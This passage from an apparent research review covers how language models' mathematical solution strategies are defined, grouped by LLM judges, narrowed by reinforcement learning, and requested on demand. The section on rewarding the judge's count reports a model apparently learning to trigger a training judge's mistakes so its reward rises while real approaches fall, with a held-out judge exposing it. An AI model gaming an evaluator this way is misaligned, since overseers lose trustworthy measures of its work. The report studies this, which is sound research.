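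Merging the 217 families into one shared list would be difficult, as the two example problems show. For the towers, the label "casework" is enough to tell the two families apart. For the coin flips, the coders separated two families that both use casework. One splits the possibilities by the total number of heads, and the other by when the walk first reaches 4. If a model used these two equally often, the shared label would leave 0.69 nats of uncertainty about which one a casework solution followed. A finer label, such as "split by time of first arrival", would remove that uncertainty but apply to few other problems.

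A label that means the same thing across ordinary problems may therefore have to be coarser than the distinctions mathematicians make within a single problem. Altabaa and Lafferty avoided this trade-off by giving every problem in a task family the same three procedures.

Some boundaries between strategies are debatable even within a problem. GPT-5.4 solved the tower problem by counting all 3⁸ colorings and subtracting those with too many cubes of some color. The study counts this as casework because the coders' notes classify counting the complement as a form of casework, but another coder could reasonably call it a third strategy. In a problem about sets of integers, the AI coders disagreed about a solution that resembled one of the human strategies. The human coders marked it as new, partly because it showed "a higher degree of mathematical creativity", which is not part of the definition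 of a strategy. In a hexagon problem, the final coding places a solution under "geometric transformation", but the solution divides the region into triangles and adds their areas, which seems to fit a different family on the coders' list better.

### Why similarity scores miss the approach

Reading every solution is slow, so researchers often measure diversity with automatic scores. Lee and colleagues tested whether these scores track differences in approach, which is close to what this report calls a strategy. They define two correct solutions as differing in approach if the solutions differ meaningfully in tools, setup or viewpoint.

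Their 80 human-labeled pairs came from 20 problems, each with two pairs the researchers considered the same and two they considered different. Two of the 17 annotators judged each pair. They agreed on 80% of pairs overall, but on 91% in intermediate algebra and only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Chance agreement is 50%, so 67% is about a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. *Beyond Accuracy* found 36 of its 50 new strategies in combinatorics and probability, where people find it hard to say whether two strategies differ.

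Lee and colleagues first compared the human labels with two common scores. One measures how many pairs of adjacent words two solutions share. The other measures the angle between the solutions' embeddings, which are vectors a model produces that are meant to represent each solution's meaning. Both scores sometimes rated two solutions with the same approach as more different than two solutions with different approaches.

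One reason is that solutions to the same problem often share their setup. In one example, the task is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15. All six sampled solutions begin by using the angle bisector theorem to divide the side of length 9 into 5 and 4. Four then apply a formula for the bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. All six reach 4√10, and most of their text covers the same things. Across the 20 problems, a typical word in a solution appeared in about 61% of the correct solutions to that problem. Both scores were much worse at separating approaches when this overlap was high.

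The triangle also shows why "different tools" can be hard to apply. The bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem, which follows from the law of cosines, so the three endings are closely related.

Paraphrase causes the opposite error. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, and found that small changes in wording and notation were enough to make solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches. For example, suppose each solution has 100 distinct words, 60 of them setup. Two solutions that share only the setup have 60 of 140 distinct words in common, a distance of 1 − 60/140 = 0.57. If a paraphrase replaces half of a solution's words, the two versions share 50 of 150 distinct words, a distance of 0.67.

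They then ran a harder test on 469 problems for which they had confirmed at least three workable approaches. An LLM judge grouped correct solutions by approach, and the researchers built pairs of four-solution sets in which one set covered one more approach than the other. They tested five diversity scores, including one that counts distinct equations and one that uses a language model to break solutions into steps, and recorded how often each score rated the set with more approaches as more diverse. The scores did well when comparing one approach with two, but much worse when comparing two with three or three with four.

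Part of this drop is expected. A set of four solutions contains six pairs, and the table shows how many of those pairs share an approach.

| Comparison | Pairs with the same approach, less diverse set | Pairs with the same approach, more diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 6 | 2 |
| Two approaches or three | 2 | 1 |
| Three approaches or four | 1 | 0 |

Four pairs change in the first comparison and only one in each of the others. A score that averages distances over pairs would therefore do worse in those harder comparisons even if it measured the approach with only moderate noise. The paraphrase test is clearer evidence that the scores respond to wording.

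This matters for discovery without labels too, because Altabaa and Lafferty's training loss rewards a latent variable for storing wording as well as strategy.

### How well a language model can judge

Lee and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.2, a problem and a set of correct solutions, and asked it to group the solutions by approach. The prompt contains their definition, a list of differences to ignore (such as notation, the order of steps and the level of detail), and an instruction to merge groups when in doubt. They added these instructions because simpler prompts had led the judge to split single approaches into several.

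The judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed, so it must have matched the final label on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, which is no better than guessing. The annotators disagreed about those pairs too, so the low agreement may not be a failure of the judge. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85% overall but matched only 57 of the 64 clear pairs, so more of its mistakes were on clear pairs.

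Annotators can agree more closely than they did in Lee and colleagues' study. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) had two mathematical annotators label 600 pairs of solutions, and their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82. The 80% agreement in Lee and colleagues' study corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 if annotators used both labels equally often. *The Illusion of Diversity* also used a different definition of a shared strategy, which was a shared mathematical plan, invariant, decomposition or substitution.

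Judging is useful only where a problem allows several approaches. Lee and colleagues' procedure for finding such problems accepted 0.7% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 33% of the MATH training set, and 49% of OlympiadBench, a harder collection. An investigator who samples solutions to easy problems may therefore see little variation in strategy because the problems allow few approaches.

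### Fewer approaches after reinforcement learning

With a judge that can group solutions, one can ask what happens to strategies during RLVR. Lee and colleagues measured the expected number of approaches among 16 correct samples. They sampled up to 64 correct solutions per problem, grouped them, and calculated how many groups a random selection of 16 would include. If there are 64 correct solutions and n_i of them use approach i, then

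coverage = Σ_i [1 − C(64 − n_i, 16) / C(64, 16)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 59 solutions use one approach, 4 use another and 1 uses a third, the coverage is 1.00 + 0.69 + 0.25 = 1.94. A rare approach thus adds less than a common one.

The experiments used two Qwen2.5 base models, trained on MATH for 100 steps, and measured coverage on 150 problems. "Ordinary RLVR" in the table is GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. Each of the other methods adds a reward based on an automatic measure of diversity.

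| Training | Coverage, 3 billion parameters | Coverage, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 1.956 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 1.786 | 1.761 |
| Reward for different embeddings (DQO) | 1.853 | 1.508 |
| Reward for different wording (DIVER) | 1.519 | 1.524 |
| Reward for different equations (DIVER) | 1.884 | 1.573 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. The diversity rewards preserved the measures they targeted, but not the number of approaches. In the run that rewarded different wording, 81% of the gain in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach.

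The decline in the smaller model is well established. Over three training runs, ordinary RLVR gave an average coverage of 1.707 with a standard deviation of 0.091, far below 2.302. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, coverage fell from 2.129 to 1.791, a smaller but still clear decline. The ranking of the trained models is less certain because it depends on the judge. The reward for different wording gave much lower coverage than ordinary RLVR when GPT-5.2 was the judge (1.519 against 1.786), but almost the same coverage when Claude was (1.756 against 1.791).

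Losing approaches did not make the models worse at solving problems when given many attempts, at least at this stage. On OlympiadBench, ordinary RLVR raised the smaller model's pass@1 from 15% to 28% and its pass@32 from 60% to 64%. The training may have improved how well the model carried out its remaining approaches enough to outweigh the loss of the others.

Other studies measure the loss without relying on a judge to classify approaches. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target and for which a program can list every valid solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of valid solutions that appeared in 320 attempts per problem fell from 34% to 11%. Pass@256 also fell, from 60% to 39%. The comparison starts at step 50 because the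 base model rarely followed the required format. The base model produced only 10% of the valid solutions, so training raised this share to 34% before it fell.

Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by their opening number and operation. For reaching 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, one group starts with "4 ×". They then split the probability of solving a problem through a particular group into two factors:

P(solve through group b) = P(start with b) · P(finish correctly, given b)

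This has the same form as a decomposition into a router and a generator, except that the researchers supplied the labels. For groups that the trained model rarely entered, it produced a valid solution in the group in 1.8% of attempts when it chose its own opening and 21.2% when the researchers supplied one. The second figure had been 11.3% at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions while starting them less often, which means training had mostly narrowed the router. An opening such as "4 ×" is a smaller choice than a strategy, but the result suggests that some lost strategies may still be available to a user who can select them.

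*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that, in 14 of 15 comparisons, a 3-billion-parameter model produced fewer kinds of solution after training. In the most extreme case, the model solved 73 of 128 Python tasks in more than one way before training and 22 after.

It is less clear whether training leaves only one strategy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, under certain conditions, GRPO and two related algorithms eventually put nearly all the probability for each problem on a single strategy. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), however, found between two and four clusters of reasoning structure on most of the 50 training problems it examined. Both findings can hold. If 60 of 64 correct solutions use one approach and 4 use another, an investigator will find two approaches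 and a coverage of 1.69, even though one approach has 94% of the probability.

### Rewarding the judge's count

If rewarding different words produces different words, one remedy is to reward different approaches, as identified by a judge. Lee and colleagues tried this with the 3-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2 was too expensive to use throughout training, so a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model grouped the correct attempts by approach. Each attempt in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n, a smoothed version of 1/√n, or 1/n. Lee and colleagues measured coverage with both judges.

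| Training | Coverage, GPT-5.2 (not used in training) | Coverage, Qwen (used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.492 | 1.708 |

According to GPT-5.2, all three bonuses left the model with fewer approaches than ordinary RLVR did. With the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell by 38% from the base model when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but by only 18% when Qwen was. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen in the base model but fewer in every model trained for the bonus.

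The size of the bonus helps explain this. Across eight correct attempts, a bonus of 1/√n adds up to 2.83 if the judge puts them all in one group and 4 if it finds two groups of four. The total is the same whether the second group is a real approach or a variation that the judge mistakes for one. A small model may learn to trigger this mistake much more easily than it learns another way to solve the problem.

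A judge that is accurate on ordinary solutions may therefore be inaccurate on solutions from a model trained to satisfy it. Before training, the judge's errors may be rare and have little effect on the average. Training makes the errors that raise the reward more common, so the judge's score becomes less accurate as it rises. A second judge not used in training can reveal the problem, as GPT-5.2 did here.

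The experiment covers only one model size, and a stronger training judge might be harder to exploit. The conclusion also relies on GPT-5.2's labels for the trained models' solutions rather than human labels. GPT-5.2's agreement with people was established on solutions from other models, though the training did not reward exploiting GPT-5.2's particular errors.

Two other groups report better results from judge-based rewards. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, used a judge from the same family as the trained model but several times larger, such as a 72-billion-parameter judge for a 7-billion-parameter model. They multiplied each attempt's learning signal by 1/n^α, where n is the number of attempts sharing its strategy and α is between 0 and 1, so that correct solutions with a common strategy counted for less. On AIME problems, pass@k averaged over k up to 256 was 0.302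 before reinforcement learning, 0.273 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.335 after training with their method. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, scored whole sets of attempts by multiplying their average correctness by the diversity of their strategies, so a wrong attempt can earn credit if it makes its set more diverse. They report gains in pass@k of up to 20%.

Higher pass@k doesn't settle the disagreement, because pass@k can rise without the model using more approaches. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the 1/n bonus reached a pass@32 of 66.2%, slightly above the 64.4% for ordinary RLVR, but GPT-5.2 found fewer approaches in its solutions. Hu and colleagues report that their models covered more of the strategies that human annotators had identified, which is more relevant evidence. The studies differ in judge size, form of reward and starting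 model, any of which might explain the different outcomes.

### Spreading attempts over different plans

A user can also get varied solutions without training the model, by asking for them in the prompt. Lee and colleagues did this by including a plan for solving the problem. GPT-5.2 proposed up to four plans per problem, and the researchers kept those that led a small model to the correct answer at least once in eight attempts. They then gave the plans to three other models and compared equal-sized sets of solutions that either all followed one plan or were split among two or four. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in 16 attempts with one plan and with four.

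| Model | Most common answer | Solution chosen by a scoring model | At least one correct (pass@16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 → 64.9 | 67.0 → 72.7 | 81.7 → 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0 → 57.4 | 46.5 → 54.9 | 69.3 → 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 → 71.6 | 72.6 → 78.8 | 83.9 → 89.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with its own plans | 67.4 → 69.8 | 74.6 → 75.8 | 84.6 → 86.7 |

Single attempts are equally accurate on average in both kinds of set, so the gains come from mixing plans. Suppose plan A succeeds 90% of the time and plan B 10%, and the user doesn't know which is better. Two attempts with the same randomly chosen plan succeed at least once with probability (0.99 + 0.19)/2 = 0.59. One attempt with each plan succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91.

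For pass@k, spreading the attempts across plans can never do worse on average than using one randomly chosen plan, because the average of the squares of two numbers is at least as large as the product of the numbers. Apart from sampling error, the experiment therefore only measures how large the improvement is. Spreading the attempts can do worse when the most common answer is chosen, since a plan that consistently leads to the same wrong answer can outvote the others. The gains in that column are therefore more informative.

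The last row is the most realistic because users normally have no stronger model to supply plans. Its gains are about a third to two-fifths as large for the most common answer and pass@16, and even smaller for the scoring model.

The model also has to be able to carry out the plan. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model to write three solutions with different approaches, and another to write the same approach in three formats. On problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches, the first copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the second. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could carry them out, the advantage was 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

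### Judging with a definition and discovering without one

An LLM judge with a written definition can group correct solutions to a problem from their text alone, and it agrees well with people when the people agree with each other. This grouping is enough to show that RLVR reduces the number of approaches. An investigator can also count the solutions in each group to estimate how often a model uses each strategy on that problem, which is what a router would specify.

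The answer depends largely on how a strategy is defined, however. The judge prompts in *FlowBalance* (2026) and *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) both treat solutions that differ only in the order of their calculations as the same strategy, and Lee and colleagues' prompt similarly excludes the order of steps. Adding a list of numbers from left to right, from right to left and in pairs would probably count as one strategy under these definitions, but Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark treats them as three. An investigator can have a judge apply either standard, but has to choose one.

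Altabaa and Lafferty's method needs no definition, but nothing in it specifies which differences to ignore, a weakness that their fixed-format benchmark hardly tested.

Huang and colleagues offer an alternative that also avoids a written definition. They ask how a training update based on one solution would affect the probability of another. If U_i is the gradient of the log-probability of solution i with respect to the model's weights, then a small update that makes solution j more likely changes the log-probability of solution i in proportion to

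K_ij = U_i · U_j

Two solutions belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and have similar values of K with all the other solutions. On correct solutions to MATH problems, pairs that a language model had labeled as using the same method reinforced each other much more than pairs labeled as using different methods. This is encouraging, but shared wording could contribute to the effect, since an update that makes a phrase more likely can also make every solution containing it more likely. Calculating K also requires the model's weights, and the method groups solutions to only one problem at a time.

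The judges have that last limitation too. An investigator who applied Altabaa and Lafferty's method to ordinary solutions could use an existing judge to test for weak recovery, by checking whether solutions to the same problem that have the same z also share an approach. Testing for strong recovery would require a judge that can compare solutions to different problems. Lee and colleagues' annotators compared only solutions to the same problem, so their 85% agreement doesn't establish that a judge can do this. It may be easier to start with proofs, because terms such as "induction" and "contradiction" mean the same thing across theorems.

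## Proof techniques and whether models follow a requested one

Labeling a proof "induction" or "contradiction" is harder than it looks, because the wording can suggest a technique that the argument doesn't use.

### Several proofs of one theorem

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

A proof by induction shows that the first case holds and that each case implies the next. For example, induction can prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

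In a direct proof, we write the sum of the first n odd numbers forwards and backwards and pair the terms. For n = 4, the pairs are 1 + 7, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 and 7 + 1. In general there are n pairs, each adding up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n² and the sum is n².

Adding "Suppose the sum is not n²" to the start of the direct proof and "This contradicts our assumption" to the end makes it look like a proof by contradiction. But the argument never uses the assumption, so deleting the two sentences leaves the direct proof intact. A program that searched for phrases like these would mislabel it.

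Other proofs are ambiguous even to a careful reader. Suppose the theorem fails, and let n be the smallest number for which it fails. Since n isn't 1, the theorem holds for n − 1, so the sum of the first n odd numbers is (n − 1)² + (2n − 1) = n², a contradiction. This proof uses its assumption, but its calculation is the induction step in another form, so a mathematician could reasonably call it a proof by contradiction or by induction.

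A proof can also use induction indirectly, through a lemma it cites. For example, given the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n(n + 1) − n = n². This derivation has no induction step, but many textbooks prove the formula by induction. If we trace every cited result back to the axioms, almost every theorem about whole numbers depends on induction, so the label "proof by induction" no longer distinguishes one proof from another. If we ignore how the cited results were proved, the label depends on which results the writer was allowed to cite.

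A formal proof may also not show which technique it uses. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) gives two proofs that if n leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7, then 5n leaves remainder 4. Both are in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The proof by Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a single command, "omega", which calls a built-in procedure for integer arithmetic. The proof by Goedel-Prover-V2-8B has nine named steps, but four restate the goal and four restate the hypothesis. Only the remaining step advances the proof, by replacing n with its remainder. Neither proof names a technique. The omega procedure assumes the opposite of the goal and derives a contradiction, but a reader can't tell that from the command.

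### Asking a model for a particular technique

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tested whether models can solve a problem using a requested technique. Their benchmark has 382 competition problems in algebra, geometry, combinatorics, number theory and calculus, most of them from proof-based competitions. The problems ask for a final answer rather than a proof of a given statement, but a solution counts as correct only if it also justifies the answer completely. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checks both the answer and the justification. The researchers compared its verdicts on 200 sampled solutions with GPT-5.4's and resolved the disagreements by hand. By this measure, the judge was 93.5% accurate.

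To find techniques to request, researchers collected human solutions and had GPT-OSS-120B summarize them and group the summaries by technique. They removed any technique that GPT-OSS-120B had used in its first attempt at the problem, which left 445 requests on 237 problems. A model succeeds if its solution is correct and uses the requested technique in a non-trivial and logically sound way.

The table gives the results for the 13 main models, along with a diversity score for the solutions they write when nobody requests a technique.

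| Model | Correct, no technique requested | Correct by the requested technique | Diversity with no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 90.8% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 77.7% | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 75.2% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 58.0% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 52.1% | 0.40 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 34.3% | 40.9% | 0.26 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 39.6% | 0.21 |
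| Kimi K2.5 | 53.5% | 29.2% | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 27.2% | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 25.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | 24.5% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 22.9% | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 21.6% | 0.24 |

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly always produced a correct solution using the requested technique. Two models did better when asked to use a particular technique than when given no such request. This may be because the two columns cover different sets of problems, or because a technique taken from a successful human solution is a useful hint.

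The lower scores are harder to interpret because the published rates combine two abilities, solving the problem and following the request. A model that solves every problem but ignores half the requests would score 50%, as would a model that tries to follow every request but solves only half the problems.

The test also doesn't measure how often a model would have used the technique without being asked. If a model already uses coordinates in 60% of its solutions to a geometry problem, using them in 90% on request is an increase of only 30 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model for which the researchers removed techniques it had already used. This puts it at a disadvantage in the ranking, as Petrov and colleagues point out, but it also makes its 21.6% the closest figure in the table to a measure of switching away from a default.

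### Whether the technique did any work

The results of this test depend on how well the judge can tell whether a solution really uses a technique. Petrov and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's judgments with GPT-5.4's on 100 correct solutions, and the two models agreed on 86. They examined the other 14 themselves and sided with GPT-OSS-120B on five, so they estimate its accuracy at 91%. The estimate assumes that both judges were right whenever they agreed.

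In the nine cases where GPT-OSS-120B was wrong, it had misjudged how much the technique mattered. Either the requested technique led to a dead end and another approach worked, or the technique was only a minor step. These are milder versions of the "suppose not" disguise, since the technique appears in the text but the proof doesn't depend on it. The success rates may therefore be a few points too high.

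GPT-5.4's five mistakes, by contrast, came from being too strict when a solution didn't name the technique or when the description of the technique was vague.

### Default variety and techniques on request

The diversity scores in the table are based on 119 problems whose human solutions fell into at least three groups. Each model wrote four solutions per problem. GPT-OSS-120B summarized the correct ones, then pooled the summaries from all models and grouped them by tools, theorems and overall structure. The score is the entropy of a model's solutions over these groups, averaged over problems. With natural logarithms, four correct solutions score 0 if they all use one technique, 0.56 if they split three to one, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two.

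Four solutions are too few to measure entropy precisely. A model that uses two techniques equally often has a true entropy of 0.69, but its expected score from four correct solutions is 0.54. If only two of the four are correct, the expected score falls to 0.35. Low accuracy can therefore make a model look less varied than it is, though this can't explain the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which solves almost every problem.

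The grouping has no correct answer, so the researchers tested its consistency. They regrouped random subsets of the solutions and counted how often two solutions stayed together or stayed apart. This figure, called the Rand index, was 88.6% when the model read summaries and 79.4% when it read the full solutions. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If solutions were spread evenly over ten groups, two unrelated groupings would agree on 82% of pairs, because most pairs would be apart in both. The comparison still suggests that summaries work better than full solutions, perhaps because they omit details that distract from the technique.

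The diversity of a model's methods by default hardly predicted how well it followed requests for a particular technique (rank correlation 0.13). GPT-5.6 Sol had a diversity score of 0.25 and a success rate of 90.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had a diversity score of 0.41 and a success rate of 27.2%. When the researchers asked for several distinct methods in one response, the diversity of those methods had a correlation of 0.90 with success on requested techniques. Asking this way raised the average number of distinct methods per problem from 1.78 to 2.39, but accuracy fell by a median of 11 percentage points.

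Decomposing GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary responses would therefore miss techniques that the model can use when asked. For a model like this, asking for a technique may give a user more control than recovering z perfectly.

### Supplying the opening of a formal proof

A more forceful method is to write the start of the proof for the model. Burton (2026) did this in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, and tested it on miniF2F, a set of 244 mathematics problems stated in Lean.

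With ordinary repeated sampling, the model proved 38 theorems in 16 attempts, 42 in 32, and still 42 in 64. Burton then started the attempts with different common Lean commands from a fixed list and added a short hint to some. The model proved 55 theorems in 16 attempts and 60 in 64. Rewording the instructions 16 ways left the total at 38, and adding irrelevant comments reduced it to 25. With hints in ordinary language and no opening command, the model proved 48.

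The gain therefore came from guidance about the proof, not from varying the prompt. This gain resembles the Countdown result, in which a trained model did much better on neglected groups of solutions when researchers supplied the opening. The net gain at 16 attempts was 17 theorems. Other provers solved 15 of these in at least three of four comparison runs, so the openings mainly helped the model find fairly easy proofs it had been missing.

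Choosing one of these openings determines much less of a proof than choosing a proof technique. "Simp" simplifies an expression and "intros" names the variables and assumptions, and either could begin a direct proof or a proof by induction. The prover is also weak by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer models.

### Different models writing the same proof

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that on one of its 15 tasks, models "converged on the same proof" for many problems. If every model writes the same proof of a theorem, there is little variation in technique to recover.

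The task consists of 200 short problems in propositional logic, which deals with statements built from words like "not" and "if". Models had to write their proofs in a Hilbert calculus, a system with three axioms and one rule, which derives q from p and "if p then q". Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave each correct proof a "fingerprint", the number of times it uses each axiom and the rule. When two models solved the same problem, their proofs often had the same fingerprint, and proofs with matching fingerprints were often identical except for the order of their steps.

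The restricted system probably explains much of this, because it leaves the model little choice of technique. It has no numbers, so induction is impossible. Its third axiom is proof by contradiction: if "not p" implies both q and "not q", then p is true. The other two axioms concern only "if", so a proof that relies on the meaning of "not" has to use the third.

The choice of proof can be narrow. One of the simplest problems is to prove that if "not A" implies "not B", then B implies A. Eight of the ten leading models succeeded, and all eight proofs had 19 steps. A natural derivation starts from the third axiom and uses the other two to chain the implications together. It also takes 19 steps: five uses of the first axiom, four of the second, one of the third and nine of the rule. It seems likely that all eight models wrote this derivation, though equal lengths don't prove it.

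However, the system leaves some freedom. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved that A implies "not not A" in 9 steps, while GPT-5.2 took 25. On another problem, GPT-5.1 took 89 steps and five other models took 25 or 29.

The comparison is also skewed toward easy problems, because it includes only those that both models solved. Even with lenient checking, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71% of the problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39%, and no other model solved more than 23%. The problems that two models both solved therefore tend to have short proofs, which leave less room for variation.

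Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had models reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, allowing them to cite Euclid's definitions, axioms and any earlier proposition. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did it once each. To compare two proofs, the researchers divided the number of results cited in both by the number cited in either. This ratio averaged about 0.68 between Opus runs but only 0.37 between a model's proof and Euclid's.

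Much of that gap reflects how much detail the proofs cite. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's, because Euclid often leaves such steps implicit. An LLM judge compared the arguments and found that about 27% of Opus's proofs took a different route from Euclid's. Fable 5.1 took a different route in 34 of the 465 proofs (7%) and GPT-6 Astra in 161 (35%). Models therefore don't all converge on one proof when they have more choice, and where they do agree with Euclid, they may be remembering proofs from their training data.

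Citations can't identify a proof technique. For example, the direct proof about odd numbers and its "suppose not" version cite the same results. Petrov and colleagues' groups of solutions are more relevant here, and they show a moderate difference between models and people. On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions didn't match any group of human solutions, and 31% of human solutions didn't match any model's.

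### Extracting strategies for automatic provers

Researchers have also tried to turn the strategies in a model's proofs into a form that a conventional program can use. In *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025) worked with CoqHammer, which searches for proofs automatically in the proof assistant Rocq, without a language model.

The researchers first asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prove a theorem step by step in ordinary language. If the model went straight from some premises to a conclusion, they treated that inference as one of its strategies. The model then generalized its steps into lemmas and wrote formal proofs of them, and had up to eight rounds to repair errors. Finally, the researchers added the lemmas that passed Rocq's checks to the results CoqHammer could cite.

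The dataset had 2,394 theorems from four software-verification projects, and the process produced 4,583 lemmas. The researchers tested CoqHammer only on theorems held out from the extraction. It proved 998 with the new lemmas and 880 without them, a gain of 13.4%. When the researchers instead asked the model directly for useful lemmas, without a proof first, CoqHammer proved 936, so nearly half the gain didn't depend on the model's proofs.

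In one example of hidden induction, the theorem is that x · xⁿ = xⁿ · x for any associative multiplication with an identity element. The usual proof is by induction on n, which CoqHammer can't do. While proving a different theorem, the model had used the fact that x¹ = x. With this as a lemma, CoqHammer could rewrite the goal as x¹ · xⁿ = xⁿ · x¹ and reduce it to the fact that 1 + n = n + 1. The resulting proof has no induction step, but it relies on addition being commutative, which Rocq's library proves by induction. About 43% of the gain came from theorems that people had proved by induction.

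The example also shows that this study uses "strategy" narrowly. The lemma x¹ = x is a fact, not a procedure for solving other problems. Such facts seem to help mainly within related material. Fang, Yao and Xiong (2026), in *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models*, repeated the method with lemmas from Rocq's standard library and tested them on separate projects. With the lemmas, CoqHammer proved 1,595 of 6,199 theorems, compared with 1,592 without them.

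Their newer method extracts short programs of proof commands instead. One program applies induction to a suitable variable, simplifies the result and tries to finish by reasoning about equalities. With these programs, the total rose to 1,972. The programs are much closer to reusable techniques and transfer between projects. But the language model extracts them from human-written proofs, so they describe human strategies, not the model's own.

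In Zhou and Li's *SCOPE* (2026), a model chooses a sequence of operations and ordinary software carries them out. This resembles a router paired with a generator, but Zhou and Li defined the operations by hand and did not test a choice between techniques.

### Testing label-free discovery on proofs

Altabaa and Lafferty use induction and contradiction to motivate their question, but they ran no theorem-proving experiment. In later studies, Petrov and colleagues show that strong models can usually follow a requested technique, and Burton shows that prescribed openings can help a weak prover. The researchers supplied the techniques and openings in both studies. None of these researchers trained a decomposition on proofs without technique labels, so it remains untested whether z would come to represent a proof technique or whether setting z would change the technique used.

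Requested proofs could provide the data for such a test. An investigator could ask a strong model to prove many theorems both directly and by induction, check the proofs, and train a smaller model on the mixture with the requests removed. Altabaa and Lafferty's method could then try to recover the two techniques from the smaller model's outputs. Unlike the traces in their benchmark, these proofs would vary in wording, length and layout as well as technique. The investigator could also give the encoder direct proofs with "suppose not" added at the start. The encoder should group these with the other direct proofs if z represents the technique, but not if z represents the opening words.

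## Making a model switch strategy on demand

A strong model will usually solve a problem with the technique a user requests, but the user has to know which one to ask for. Researchers have tried to remove that requirement by training a model to change its response when a number in the prompt changes, or by having the model list several plans before solving the problem.

### Training a model to respond to a number

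Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, put a short prefix such as "Strategy 3 |" before each question. The number z runs from 1 to 5 and has no meaning at the start. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks z at random, and the model writes several responses to the question with that prefix.
2. A checker marks each response right or wrong.
3. The program computes the probability of every token in each response under all five prefixes.
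4. Each response earns a correctness reward, plus a token reward for being likelier under its own z than under the average z. An optional KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original behavior.
5. GRPO makes the responses with high total rewards more likely.

To use the trained model, a user generates one response for each value of z. The token reward is

Σ_t log [p(y_t | x, z, earlier tokens) / average over z′ of p(y_t | x, z′, earlier tokens)]

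Suppose a token has probability 0.8 under its own z and 0.2 under each of the other four. The average is (0.8 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.32, so the token's reward is log(0.8/0.32) = 0.92 nats. If its probability were 0.8 under all five prefixes, the reward would be zero.

Shah and colleagues describe the average reward as an estimate of the mutual information between z and the response, but the reward can be much larger than the mutual information. With five equally likely prefixes, the mutual information is at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, whereas ten tokens like the one above would receive a total reward of 9.2. The formula gives all five prefixes equal weight at every token, even when earlier tokens have revealed which one is in use. A response can therefore be rewarded repeatedly for a recurring habit, such as an unusual separator after each step, but only once for a single choice of method.

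### Results in arithmetic

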